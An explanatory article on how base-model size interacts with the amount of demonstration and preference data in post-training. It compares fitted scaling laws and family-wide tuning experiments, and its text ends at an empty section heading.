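# How base model size changes the returns to instruction and preference data

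## What does it mean for a larger model to need fewer examples?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, which it does by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Companies and research groups turn base models into assistants by training them further on sample answers to imitate and on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Good examples are expensive, so it is useful to know whether a larger base model needs fewer of them. Interest in this question grew after LIMA, a 2023 experiment in which about a thousand curated examples made a base model behave like a fairly good assistant. Results published since then seem to conflict, but much of the disagreement is about what "need" means.

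Model size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, given in millions (M) or billions (B). Pretraining tokens measure how much text a base model was trained on, and a "more heavily pretrained" model is one trained on more tokens at the same size.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what a base model lacks by comparing two models of the same size. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

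The first kind of example is the demonstration, a prompt paired with a response for the model to imitate. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) reprints one from Dolly, a public collection. The prompt is "How do I start running?" and the response is a short paragraph recommending comfortable shoes, a gradual move from walking to jogging, and rest days. Instruction tuning trains the base model on many such pairs with the same next-token objective as pretraining, except that the prompt's tokens usually do not count towards the loss.

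A preference comparison is a prompt with two responses and a label for the better one. In an example from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run. If a labeller picks the second reply, that makes one comparison.

A reward model turns comparisons into a scoring rule. It is a language model adapted to output a single number r for a prompt and response, and in the standard version, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

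P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training pushes the scores apart until the probabilities they imply fit the labels. A score gap of 1 in A's favor means a 73% chance that A wins, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance.

Preference tuning then trains the policy, the model that writes the responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The OpenAI paper that established this method, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), subtracts a penalty of β·log(π/π₀) from the reward, where π is the probability the policy now gives its response and π₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO)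 updates the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Even counting examples takes care. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. These comparisons overlap so heavily that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled them in as separate examples. Demonstrations also vary in length. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) took four datasets from companies' production tasks for *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, and the datasets differed about twentyfold in response tokens per example.

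### How assistant behaviour gets a score

Assistant behaviour means answering a request instead of continuing its text, obeying stated constraints, and writing in a way people prefer. Many studies also include answering correctly. Researchers score these behaviours in four main ways, and the scores do not always agree.

Validation loss is the average prediction error on held-out examples, where lower is better. It is usually measured in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian-first models, found that late in instruction tuning, a 3.2B model's loss was about 0.145 nats lower than a 1.5B model's on identical training batches. The larger model therefore gave each correct token roughly 16% more probability, on a geometric average.

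Loss is easy to measure and a decent guide to output quality when the model, dataset and tuning method stay the same. Under those conditions, O'Neill and colleagues found that runs with lower loss also tended to get better scores from an automated judge. This relation did not hold across model families. Before any tuning on these tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of them but still scored worse. Loss can also be a poor guide to when to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues saw validation loss worsen after one pass over their demonstrations, but human ratings kept improving with more passes, and they trained for sixteen.

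Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or a language model, prefers one model's response to another's. Human judges preferred Ouyang and colleagues' 175B assistant to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Human judges are noisy (two of the team's labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons), and model judges can be badly wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's general-purpose demonstrations and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. GPT-4o, judging their answers to school maths questions, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time, even though that copy got 14.7% of the questions right and the maths-tuned copy got 46.5%.

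Instruction-following tests don't use judges. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words" or "use no commas". In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. A looser check that ignores things like stray bold type raised the second figure to 79.3%. Two studies may therefore report "IFEval accuracy" scores several points apart for the same model.

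Finally, task accuracy is the share of right answers on maths, coding or question-answering problems. It reflects both how well the model has learned an assistant's style and how much knowledge and reasoning ability it has, and this mix affects how many examples it appears to need. In Raghavendra and colleagues' error analysis, formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 demonstrations, whereas reasoning mistakes kept falling up to the full training set. Researchers who score formatting will therefore conclude that models need very little data.

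### Need, gain and distance

The claim that a larger model needs fewer examples can refer to any of three quantities.

*Examples to a fixed level* is the number of tuning examples a model needs to reach a stated score or loss. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) defines data efficiency this way and measures it on 30 specialised tasks with a single 8B model. Some tasks took a few dozen examples to reach human-level accuracy, and others took thousands. The choice of task can therefore change the number about a hundredfold even when model size is fixed.

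*Gain per doubling* is how much the score or loss improves when the amount of tuning data doubles. It describes the slope of the curve, so a high starting point doesn't increase it.

*Distance from the base* is how far tuning moves the model. One can measure it in the parameters, as the straight-line distance between their values before and after tuning, or in the outputs, as the change in the probabilities of responses (the quantity in the RLHF penalty above). The experimenter largely sets this distance, so a short one is not good evidence that the model needed little change. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, for a 30M model, the distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and did not depend on the length of pretraining. Distance in the parameters is also hard to compare across sizes, because a model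 with more parameters covers a greater total distance even when each parameter moves equally far.

The first two quantities can be far apart. Suppose we tune a 1B and an 8B model on the same demonstrations, then evaluate both on the same test.

| Demonstrations | 1B score | Gain from doubling | 8B score | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | | 45.0 | |
| 500 | 30.0 | | 50.0 | |
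| 1,000 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| 2,000 | 43.3 | 6.3 | 68.0 | 8.0 |
| 4,000 | 49.0 | 5.7 | 74.4 | 6.4 |

The 8B model needs far fewer examples than the 1B model to reach a score of 50. It gets there with 500 demonstrations, while the 1B model still falls short with 4,000. The 8B model also gains more points from every doubling of the data in the table. These findings are compatible because a model can need less data to reach a given score and still benefit more from additional data.

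The same numbers give a trade-off rate, the factor by which tuning data can shrink when model size doubles and performance stays the same. If the 1B model's curve continues in the same way, the model will reach a score of 50 at about 4,600 demonstrations, roughly nine times what the 8B model needs. Going from 1B to 8B takes three doublings, so the rate at that score is a little over 2 per doubling. At a score of 60, it is about 2.7. Unless the curves are parallel, the trade-off rate depends on the score at which it is measured.

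Another measure is the total improvement over the untuned model, which papers often call "the gain". After 4,000 demonstrations it is 34.0 points for the 1B model and 29.4 for the 8B. By this measure the larger model benefits less from tuning, even though it benefits more from each doubling of the data in the same table. A similar difference in measures may explain two published claims that seem to conflict but can both be true of the same pair of models. *DS²-Instruct* (2026), which presents a method for generating training data in specialised fields, found that gains shrank as Qwen models grew and suggested that larger models may rely less on such data. Raghavendra and colleagues varied the amount of data and concluded that larger Llama models make better use of additional data.

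The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as a fraction of remaining errors. In the table, each doubling removes 10% of the 1B model's remaining errors and 20% of the 8B model's. If those rates continue to 16,000 demonstrations, the final doubling adds 4.6 points for the 1B model but only 4.1 for the 8B, because the 8B has fewer errors left to remove. The smaller model then gains more points, even though the larger one still removes twice the fraction of its remaining errors. Neither measure is the correct one, since a move from 98% to 99% adds only one point but eliminates half of the failures.

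Loss has the same ambiguity. When O'Neill and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 5,000 to 15,000, validation loss fell by about 20% on one task and 8% on another, and the percentages hardly differed between 4B, 8B and 14B models. Since the larger models started from a lower loss, the same percentage reduction was a smaller drop in nats for them.

When a base model already scores near the maximum on a benchmark, its change in score after tuning is a poor measure of how much it learned. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) counts a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts succeeds. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Llama 3 70B base model already scored 95.4%, so tuning could have added at most 4.6 points; the tuned version scored 91.5%. On the harder Math-500, tuning took a 3B Llama from 29.0% to 67.2%. These two results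 are weak evidence that small models learn more from examples, because the 70B model had so little room to improve. An average score can also hide a ceiling on some parts of a benchmark. *Eureka* (2024) found that strong models scored close to 100% on IFEval's instructions about response language and below 80% on those about keywords and length.

Because labellers disagree, the highest accuracy a model can reach is lower on preference data than on most other data. If two labellers from the same pool agree 72.6% of the time, no reward model, however large, can predict a single labeller's choices much more than 84% of the time. A reward model with an accuracy in the seventies may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks.

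### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparisons between model sizes should use identical data, because the choice of dataset accounted for 56 to 87% of the variation in final loss in O'Neill and colleagues' runs, easily enough to hide an effect of model size. Identical data may still suit some base models better than others. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) found that a dataset helped a base model more when the model already gave the dataset's text a high probability.

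The number of passes over the data should match as well, because repetition can substitute for new examples. With the total number of updates fixed, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better reasoning scores from fewer demonstrations repeated more often. O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite for validation loss on their company tasks, where fresh examples beat repeated ones in all twelve comparisons of 10,000 examples against 5,000. A study that lets the number of passes vary with dataset size therefore changes two variables at once. Even equal passes can affect model sizes differently, since a 1.7B model overfitted faster than the 8B models on the same 5,000 demonstrations.

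Each model size also needs a suitable learning rate, and there is no standard value. Lambert puts the usual rate for instruction tuning at a tenth to a hundredth of the pretraining rate, while the short runs in *Neurograf v1* did best at the peak pretraining rate. O'Neill and colleagues found one rate that worked for models from 0.6B to 32B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. At three times that rate, training became unstable, mostly in the larger models, and all sixteen runs of Llama 3.1 8B ended no better than the untuned model. Using the higher rate for every size would have made large models appear to gain little from demonstrations.

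Batch size, the number of examples used for each update, can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Raghavendra and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, but for datasets above 1,000 examples they used a batch size of 128 for the 70B model and 16 for the smaller ones. Over three passes through 7,500 maths problems, an 8B model therefore gets about 1,400 updates and the 70B model gets 176. Their comparison is still useful, but the difference between its curves is not due to model size alone.

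Keeping the pretraining recipe the same is the hardest condition to meet, because few researchers can afford to pretrain their own models. Most compare sizes within one public family, such as Qwen3 or Llama 3, and assume that its members share their training text and design. This is much better than comparing across families, but the members may still have been trained on different numbers of tokens. If so, an effect credited to size may be partly due to the extra text.

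## How do fitted scaling laws trade model size against tuning examples?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Researchers choose the form of the formula, then fit its constants to the results of many training runs. A law that includes both model size and the number of tuning examples shows how much of one can replace the other at a given loss. Fitting such a law requires base models of different sizes pretrained with the same recipe, and teams at OpenAI and Google pretrained their own.

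### Pretraining measured as extra data

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) measured the value of pretraining in characters of Python code. They pretrained models on English text, with sizes spanning four orders of magnitude, and fine-tuned them on varying amounts of Python. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. A model without pretraining needs more Python to reach the same loss as a pretrained model of the same size fine-tuned on D_F characters. The additional amount is the *effective data transferred*, D_T. For a 40M-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, D_T was about a thousand times D_F, or some 300 million characters.

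When tuning data were scarce, a simple formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word position. Tuning data is "scarce" when it is at most a tenth of what a model of that size would need to get within about 1% of its best possible performance. For models pretrained on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Doubling the model size therefore raises D_T by 30%, while doubling the tuning data raises it by 13%. Since β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger increases effective data about as much as using a hundred times more tuning data. Doubling the model size is equivalent to multiplying the tuning data by 2^(0.38/0.18), or about 4.3.

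This factor holds D_T equal, whereas the trade-off rate defined earlier holds performance equal. D_T compares each model with an unpretrained model of its own size, so two models with the same D_T have the same loss only if their unpretrained counterparts also perform alike. With little Python data, the unpretrained models did perform alike, because they all reached the same limit and more parameters stopped helping. With more data, larger unpretrained models do better than smaller ones, so the rate at equal loss should be higher than 4.3. The team could not calculate that rate because they found no good formula for the unpretrained models.

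Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on an even mix of text and code in other programming languages. β stayed at 0.38, but α fell to 0.096, so the increase in tuning data that matches a doubling of model size rose from a factor of 4.3 to about 15. The factor rose because extra Python helped less, since the models had already learned more of the relevant material in pretraining. A high trade-off rate can therefore reflect a small benefit from additional examples rather than a larger benefit from model size.

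Pretraining could even hurt performance when tuning data was plentiful. With more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, 1M-parameter models did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. The small pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data they needed to get close to their best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", on the idea that pretraining had left the parameters unable to adapt fully. They saw it only in small models and thought large ones might behave differently. They did not look for training settings that might have fixed it.

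The formula also implies that pretraining contributes less, relative to the tuning data, as those data accumulate. Each doubling of D_F cuts the ratio of D_T to D_F by 43%. That conclusion depends partly on the shape of the formula. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) multiplies a term for pretraining tokens by a power of the number of tuning examples. Under that law, for a given amount of pretraining, an unpretrained model would need the same multiple of the tuning data to match the pretrained model, however many examples there are.

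The models learned to continue raw Python files, without any demonstrations. Hernandez and colleagues said it was unclear how far their findings would apply to supervised tuning.

### A joint law for size and examples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a law to supervised tuning:

loss = A / (N^a × D^b) + E

N is model size, D is the number of tuning examples, and E is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The part of the loss above E is the *reducible loss*. The exponents a and b describe how quickly it shrinks as the model or the dataset grows.

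The Google team pretrained English–German and English–Chinese models with 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B and 16B parameters, then tuned them on translation between each pair of languages and on summarising news articles in four languages. When they updated all the parameters, they used 100,000 to 4.5 million examples for German translation, 1 million to 25 million for Chinese translation, and 100,000 to 900,000 for summarisation. They used 8,000 to 100,000 examples for LoRA and for prompt tuning, which trains only a short string of artificial input tokens. They fitted the law to the smaller models and datasets, and held out the 16B models and some of the larger datasets to test its predictions.

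Under the law, two models with the same A and E have equal loss when N^a × D^b is equal. Doubling N multiplies N^a by 2^a, so D^b can fall by a factor of 2^a, and D by a factor of 2^(a/b), without changing the loss. The table below gives the values of a and b that Zhang and colleagues published, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Task | Tuning method | a | b | Reducible loss removed by doubling size | Reducible loss removed by doubling data | Trade-off rate |
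|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | All parameters | 0.52 | 0.15 | 30% | 9.9% | 11 |
| English–Chinese | All parameters | 0.34 | 0.14 | 21% | 9.2% | 5 |
| Summarisation | All parameters | 0.24 | 0.087 | 15% | 5.9% | 7 |
| English–German | LoRA | 0.36 | 0.081 | 22% | 5.5% | 22 |
| English–Chinese | LoRA | 0.31 | 0.025 | 19% | 1.7% | 5,400 |
| Summarisation | LoRA | 0.11 | 0.03 | 7% | 2.1% | 13 |
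| English–German | Prompt tuning | 0.40 | 0.051 | 24% | 3.5% | 230 |
| English–Chinese | Prompt tuning | 0.33 | 0.015 | 20% | 1.0% | 4.2 million |
| Summarisation | Prompt tuning | 0.10 | 0.025 | 7% | 1.7% | 16 |

With all parameters trainable, then, doubling the model replaces roughly five to eleven times as much tuning data. On examples to a fixed level, this is a large advantage for the bigger model. (The exponents for pretraining tokens, which the team fitted separately, were smaller than those for model size in all nine settings.)

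Because the law multiplies its two factors, doubling the data removes the same fraction of the reducible loss at every model size. A larger model has less reducible loss, so its loss falls by fewer nats. With the German constants and a million examples, a 1B model has about 0.32 nats of reducible loss, and a second million examples would remove 0.031. An 8B model has about 0.11 nats, and a second million would remove 0.011. According to this law, the larger model also needs far fewer examples to reach a given loss.

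That second conclusion depends on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, as in loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E, a given doubling of the data would reduce loss by the same number of nats at every model size. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on held-out results. For model size, the multiplied version had a modest advantage, with lower average error on German (0.0048 against 0.0079) and Chinese (0.018 against 0.022) but slightly higher error on summarisation (0.014 against 0.013).

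### How firm are the rates?

The rates of 5,400 and 4.2 million make no sense as practical advice. They are so large because b is in the denominator of an exponent. When extra examples barely lower the loss, b is small, and it takes an enormous number of examples to match any improvement from size. Because of rounding, the published b of 0.015 could stand for anything from 0.0145 to 0.0155, which would put the rate anywhere between 2.6 million and 7.1 million. The rates for training all parameters are steadier but still imprecise. If b on German were 0.12 instead of 0.15, the rate would be 20, and if it were 0.18, the rate would be 7.

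The datasets covered too narrow a range of sizes to show most of these trades directly. Under the fitted law, an 8B model tuned on 100,000 German examples should match a 1B model tuned on 135 million, but the largest German dataset had 4.5 million. With LoRA on Chinese, the largest dataset was only 12.5 times the smallest. If the fit is right, no two model sizes reached the same loss there, so the rate at which model size trades against examples is entirely an extrapolation.

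Another difficulty is that, for each task and tuning method, the law uses the same floor, E, for all model sizes. A 1B model could therefore match a 16B model at any loss above E, given enough examples, which is hard to believe over a wide range of sizes. If small models have higher floors, they cannot reach some losses with any number of examples, and the true rate at those losses is infinite. The fitted floors also look unreliable. On summarisation, E was 0.98 when all parameters were trainable, 0.2 with LoRA and 0.0005 with prompt tuning. Some difference between methods is reasonable, but a floor of almost zero would mean that a large enough model could predict nearly every word of a human-written summary. A floor that is too low also makes the fitted exponents too low, because the curve appears to have further to fall.

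The predictions for 16B models were often poor, especially with LoRA and prompt tuning on Chinese. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to fitting only four model sizes and to unstable pretraining of the 16B English–Chinese model, which had also missed its predicted loss before any tuning. With LoRA on Chinese, the average error on held-out results was 0.026 nats, which is larger than the expected gain from doubling the data (at most 0.015 nats). The team also chose learning rates and batch sizes on the 1B models and reused them for the other sizes, which may have worsened the larger models' results.

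Another weakness of the rate of 11 on German is that equal loss is a poor guide to equal translation quality when all parameters are trainable. In that setting, the correlation across model sizes between loss and a standard automatic score of translation quality was only 0.18. In the other settings, the correlation between loss and output quality was at least 0.89 in absolute value.

Translation and summarisation are also much narrower than an assistant's work. The source text largely determines what counts as a good translation, while a request for advice has many good answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of tasks might have biased the results, and left open-ended writing and mixtures of tasks for later work.

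### The first few thousand examples

Zhang and colleagues' smallest datasets had 8,000 examples, or 100,000 when all parameters were trainable. Many instruction-tuning datasets are smaller than that. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) included smaller datasets in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*. They tuned 30 models, from under 100M to about 7B parameters, on between 200 and 1.6 million examples, searching for suitable learning rates and batch sizes for each model. The data covered translation, headline writing and FLAN, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. FLAN is closer to an assistant's work than the other two, although its answers average only 12 tokens.

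With few tuning examples, the loss did not follow a power law. Under a power law with a floor, no doubling of the data cuts the loss by a larger percentage than the doubling before it. For the smallest GPT-2 model on FLAN, going from 200 to 400 examples cut the loss by 2.2%, but going from 51,200 to 102,400 cut it by 10.1%. The final doubling, to 1.6 million, cut it by 9.5%. The loss curve was almost flat at first, a stretch Lin and colleagues call the "pre-power phase", then steepened and took the shape of a power law.

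Their explanation is that the model has already learned something about the task from pretraining. They express this as a *pre-learned data size*, D_l, and add it to the contribution of the tuning data:

loss = B / (D_l + D^b) + E

As a hypothetical example, suppose b is 0.5 and D_l is 100, which is what 10,000 examples would contribute (10,000^0.5 = 100). Going from 200 to 400 examples raises the denominator from 114 to 120 and removes about 5% of the reducible loss. Going from 1 million to 2 million raises it from 1,100 to 1,514 and removes 27%. The first few hundred examples make little difference because the model starts with the equivalent of 10,000. If D_l is 300 instead, going from 200 to 400 removes less than 2%. Across all the models and datasets, the version with D_l had an average fitting error of 0.007, compared with 0.036 for a power law with the same number of constants.

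In Zhang and colleagues' law, a larger model multiplies the value of the tuning data, so the trade-off rate is the same at every loss. In the law with a pre-learned data term, D_l, that term adds a fixed amount to the tuning data. If two models differ only in D_l, the advantage is very large when examples are few and fades once both models have seen far more data than the pre-learned amount. In the limit the trade-off rate falls to 1, meaning that size no longer saves any examples.

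Lin and colleagues do not give a rule for how D_l changes with model size. They fitted every constant separately for each model and left the inclusion of model size for future work. Their published losses nevertheless allow direct comparisons within a family. These are some of the results on FLAN:

| Examples | GPT-2, 124M | GPT-2, 1.5B | OPT, 1.3B | OPT, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.386 | 3.306 | 2.447 | 2.021 |
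| 12,800 | 3.546 | 2.774 | 2.042 | 1.865 |
| 204,800 | 2.449 | 2.058 | 1.742 | 1.770 |
| 1,638,400 | 1.791 | 1.555 | 1.513 | 1.697 |

With 200 examples, the 1.5B GPT-2 had about the same loss as the 124M model with 23,500, by interpolation between the measured points. This 117-fold saving over 3.6 doublings of model size gives a trade-off rate of about 3.8 per doubling. At a loss of 2.45, the larger model needed 51,200 examples and the smaller one four times as many, for a rate of 1.5. At the lowest loss the 124M model reached, the rate was about 1.3. The saving shrank much as a head start would, and even the highest rate was below the 5 to 11 from Zhang and colleagues' law. The larger GPT-2 also improved by fewer nats than the smaller one in 12 of the 13 doublings of the data.

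Meta's OPT models show a more extreme version of this. The 6.7B model was far ahead of the 1.3B model at 200 examples but had fallen behind by 204,800. On translation, the 6.7B model's loss fell only from 1.99 to 1.74 between the smallest and largest datasets, while the 1.3B model's fell from 2.76 to 0.88. Diminishing returns to size could close the gap between the models but should not reverse it. The training settings probably did not suit the 6.7B model, despite the search, so the reversal is weak evidence that larger models learn less from demonstrations.

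Lin and colleagues found that nearly all their models had left the pre-power phase by the time their loss fell below about 2.2, whatever the task. Stronger models left it with fewer examples. In the formula, a larger D_l alone would delay the exit, so strong and weak models must differ in the other constants too. Lin and colleagues had no explanation for the threshold. If it holds generally, a thousand demonstrations may fall on the flat part of the curve for a weak base model and on the steep part for a strong one.

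### A test on newer models

O'Neill and colleagues directly tested how model size and data interact, using Qwen3 models with 4B, 8B and 14B parameters. They trained the models using LoRA, with one pass over 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples, and kept the learning rate and batch size the same throughout. Tripling the data cut validation loss by about 20% on the leasing task and 8% on the security task at all three model sizes.

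All three authors work at Baseten, which tunes models for customers and so has a commercial interest in showing that more training data helps. Both datasets came from customers. For each example, a model wrote an answer, then revised it in response to an automated evaluator's criticism until it passed. The resulting demonstrations are cleaner than those in most public collections, so adding more of them probably helps more. Tripling the examples also tripled the updates, from 625 to 1,875, so the experiment cannot separate the value of new examples from the value of longer training.

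Larger models gained fewer nats from the same additional data, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' multiplicative law. Under an additive law, the drop in nats would have been equal across sizes, and the percentage drop would have risen with model size. But the multiplicative law predicts an equal percentage cut in *reducible* loss, and these percentages refer to total loss. If half of the 4B model's loss on the leasing task were irreducible, the multiplicative law, with the model-size exponent that O'Neill and colleagues fitted on that task, would predict a cut of 20% at 4B and about 16% at 14B. The additive law would predict 20% and 24%. The observed cut of about 20% at every size lies between these predictions, and would fit the multiplicative law best if the irreducible loss were low. A 14B model is only 3.5 times the size of a 4B model, which is too narrow a range to tell these possibilities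 apart with any confidence.

In a separate set of runs with 5,000 examples, O'Neill and colleagues fitted loss against model size for six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. The exponents were 0.31 to 0.40 with LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 with all parameters trainable. The full-parameter range falls within the 0.24 to 0.52 that Zhang and colleagues found for full-parameter tuning, which is decent agreement given the different models, tasks and dataset sizes.

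O'Neill and colleagues also examined how to measure the size of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Three such models performed roughly like ordinary models whose size is the geometric mean of the active and total parameter counts. To apply a trade-off rate to a model with 30.5B total parameters and 3.3B active ones, one would therefore treat its size as about 10B.

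The company did not publish a trade-off rate, but its results imply a rough upper limit. Tripling the data cut total loss by 20% on the leasing task and 8% on the security task, which implies a b of at least 0.20 and 0.08 respectively. Any floor on the loss would make both values higher. Combining these values with the fitted LoRA exponents for size (0.31 and 0.32) gives trade-off rates of at most about 3 for leasing and 19 for security, if Zhang and colleagues' law holds. These limits are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the leasing size exponent runs from 0.14 to 0.70, and its upper end would allow a rate of 11. The size exponents were almost identical, so most of the difference between the two limits comes from how much the additional examples helped on each task.

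## What happens when several sizes of one family get the same demonstrations?

The fitted laws predict loss, mostly on translation and summarisation, but people building an assistant care more about whether it answers correctly and does what the prompt asked. Several teams have tested these abilities by tuning every size in one family of base models on the same growing set of demonstrations and scoring the results on benchmarks. The larger models nearly always needed far fewer examples to reach a given score. They did not always gain more from additional examples, and the exceptions follow a pattern.

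### Llama from 7B to 70B

Raghavendra and colleagues covered the widest range of model sizes. They tuned all the parameters of Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, making three passes over the data. They trained on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, stopping earlier when a training set had too few.

The team chose four kinds of task. The maths data were GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. The "multihop" data were 2,700 questions, many of which require the model to link two facts. For example, to say what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, the model must first work out that she was Shirley Temple. For instruction following, the team trained on 5,000 prompts from Conifer, a collection of requests with many constraints each, and tested on IFEval. The coding data were 10,000 examples. Because 70B models are expensive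 to train, the team ran fewer experiments at that size and left coding out of the size comparison.

For each model and task they fitted a curve of the form

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the benchmark score in percent and D is the number of demonstrations. The constant a is the score the formula gives for a single demonstration. Each doubling of D multiplies the score by 2^(1/b), so a smaller b means a steeper curve.

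The table below applies this formula to Llama 3. Only a and b come from Raghavendra and colleagues. The other columns are calculated from their fits, so the scores are points on smoothed curves, not measurements.

| Task | Size | a | b | Score at 100 | Score at 1,000 | Points added by doubling 1,000 | Rise relative to the score | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
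| Maths | 8B | 18.18 | 7.28 | 34.2 | 47.0 | 4.7 | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| Maths | 70B | 32.07 | 9.07 | 53.3 | 68.7 | 5.5 | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Multihop | 8B | 10.81 | 6.91 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 3.1 | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Multihop | 70B | 23.58 | 8.37 | 40.9 | 53.8 | 4.6 | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Conifer | 8B | 33.35 | 13.52 | 46.9 | 55.6 | 2.9 | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Conifer | 70B | 37.85 | 11.83 | 55.9 | 67.9 | 4.1 | 6.0% | 12.7% |

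The 70B model needs far fewer examples than the 8B model to reach a given accuracy. On maths, the 70B curve reaches 53.3% with 100 demonstrations, while the 8B curve needs about 2,500. That is 25 times the data for a little over three halvings of model size, a trade-off rate of about 2.8 times the data per halving. On Conifer, the 8B model needs about 1,070 examples to match the 70B model at 100, a rate of 2.1. On multihop questions, it would need about 9,800, more than three times the number available, so it does not catch up within the available data. These rates are all below the 5 to 11 that Zhang and colleagues' law gives for full-parameter tuning, although that law compares models at equal loss rather than equal accuracy.

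Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that larger and better base models "scale even better" during tuning. The "better" part rests on comparisons across families, such as Llama 3 8B against Llama 2 7B. Their fits support the claim about size when gains are measured in points, since doubling the data from 1,000 examples adds more at 70B than at 8B on all three tasks. The 70B model's advantage is wider still when gains are measured as a share of remaining errors. But on maths and multihop questions, each doubling raises the 70B model's score by a smaller percentage than the 8B model's. Instruction following is the only task where the 70B model gains more by all three measures.

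In Llama 2, too, the largest model gains the most points but not the largest percentage. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 maths examples adds 1.8 points at 7B, 2.7 at 13B and 6.4 at 70B, but the percentage rise is 12% at 7B, 10% at 13B and 11% at 70B. On Conifer, the 70B model again has both the largest gain in points and the steepest curve. O'Neill and colleagues measured loss instead of scores and saw about the same percentage improvement at 4B, 8B and 14B. Points are probably the most useful unit for a company deciding whether to pay for another thousand demonstrations, and the claim that larger models gain more from the same demonstrations holds when gains are measured in points.

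### How much the slopes can bear

The 70B model starts about 20 points ahead on maths, and no plausible error in the fits would remove that lead. The differences in slope are much smaller, and the evidence for them is weaker.

Raghavendra and colleagues published two fits for Llama 3 8B, one for comparing families and one for comparing sizes. On Conifer, the first has b = 11.90 and the second has b = 13.52. With the first, each doubling raises the score by 6.0% at both sizes, so the larger model no longer has an advantage in percentage terms. It still gains more points per doubling, 4.1 against 3.3 for the 8B model, but the second fit  gives a wider gap of 4.1 against 2.9. Since two fits of the same model on the same task can differ this much, a similar gap between two model sizes is weak evidence of a real difference.

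The curves can also miss individual results. An 8B model tuned on 1,000 multihop examples got 36% of the test questions right, while the fitted curve gives 29.4%. The multihop test has only 100 questions, so sampling error alone is about five points either way.

On a logarithmic data axis, every curve of this form bends upwards, including the smallest model's, because each doubling of the data multiplies a score that is already higher than before. Raghavendra and colleagues read the bend in the larger models' curves as a rising rate of improvement, but the formula produces it at every size. The formula also has no ceiling, and would take the 70B model past 100% on maths at about 30,000 examples. Real curves have to flatten before then, and the formula can't be used to predict where they will flatten or which size will do so first.

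The mismatch in batch sizes also matters for small datasets, where the team found that batch size had a big effect. With 100 examples, the 8B model received 150 updates and the 70B model about 20. If that was too few for the 70B model, its true lead at 100 examples is larger than the fits suggest.

GSM8K is public, so its test questions could have leaked into the pretraining text. To check for this, the team re-tested the 8B models on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and saw a similar improvement with more data.

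### Format first, reasoning later

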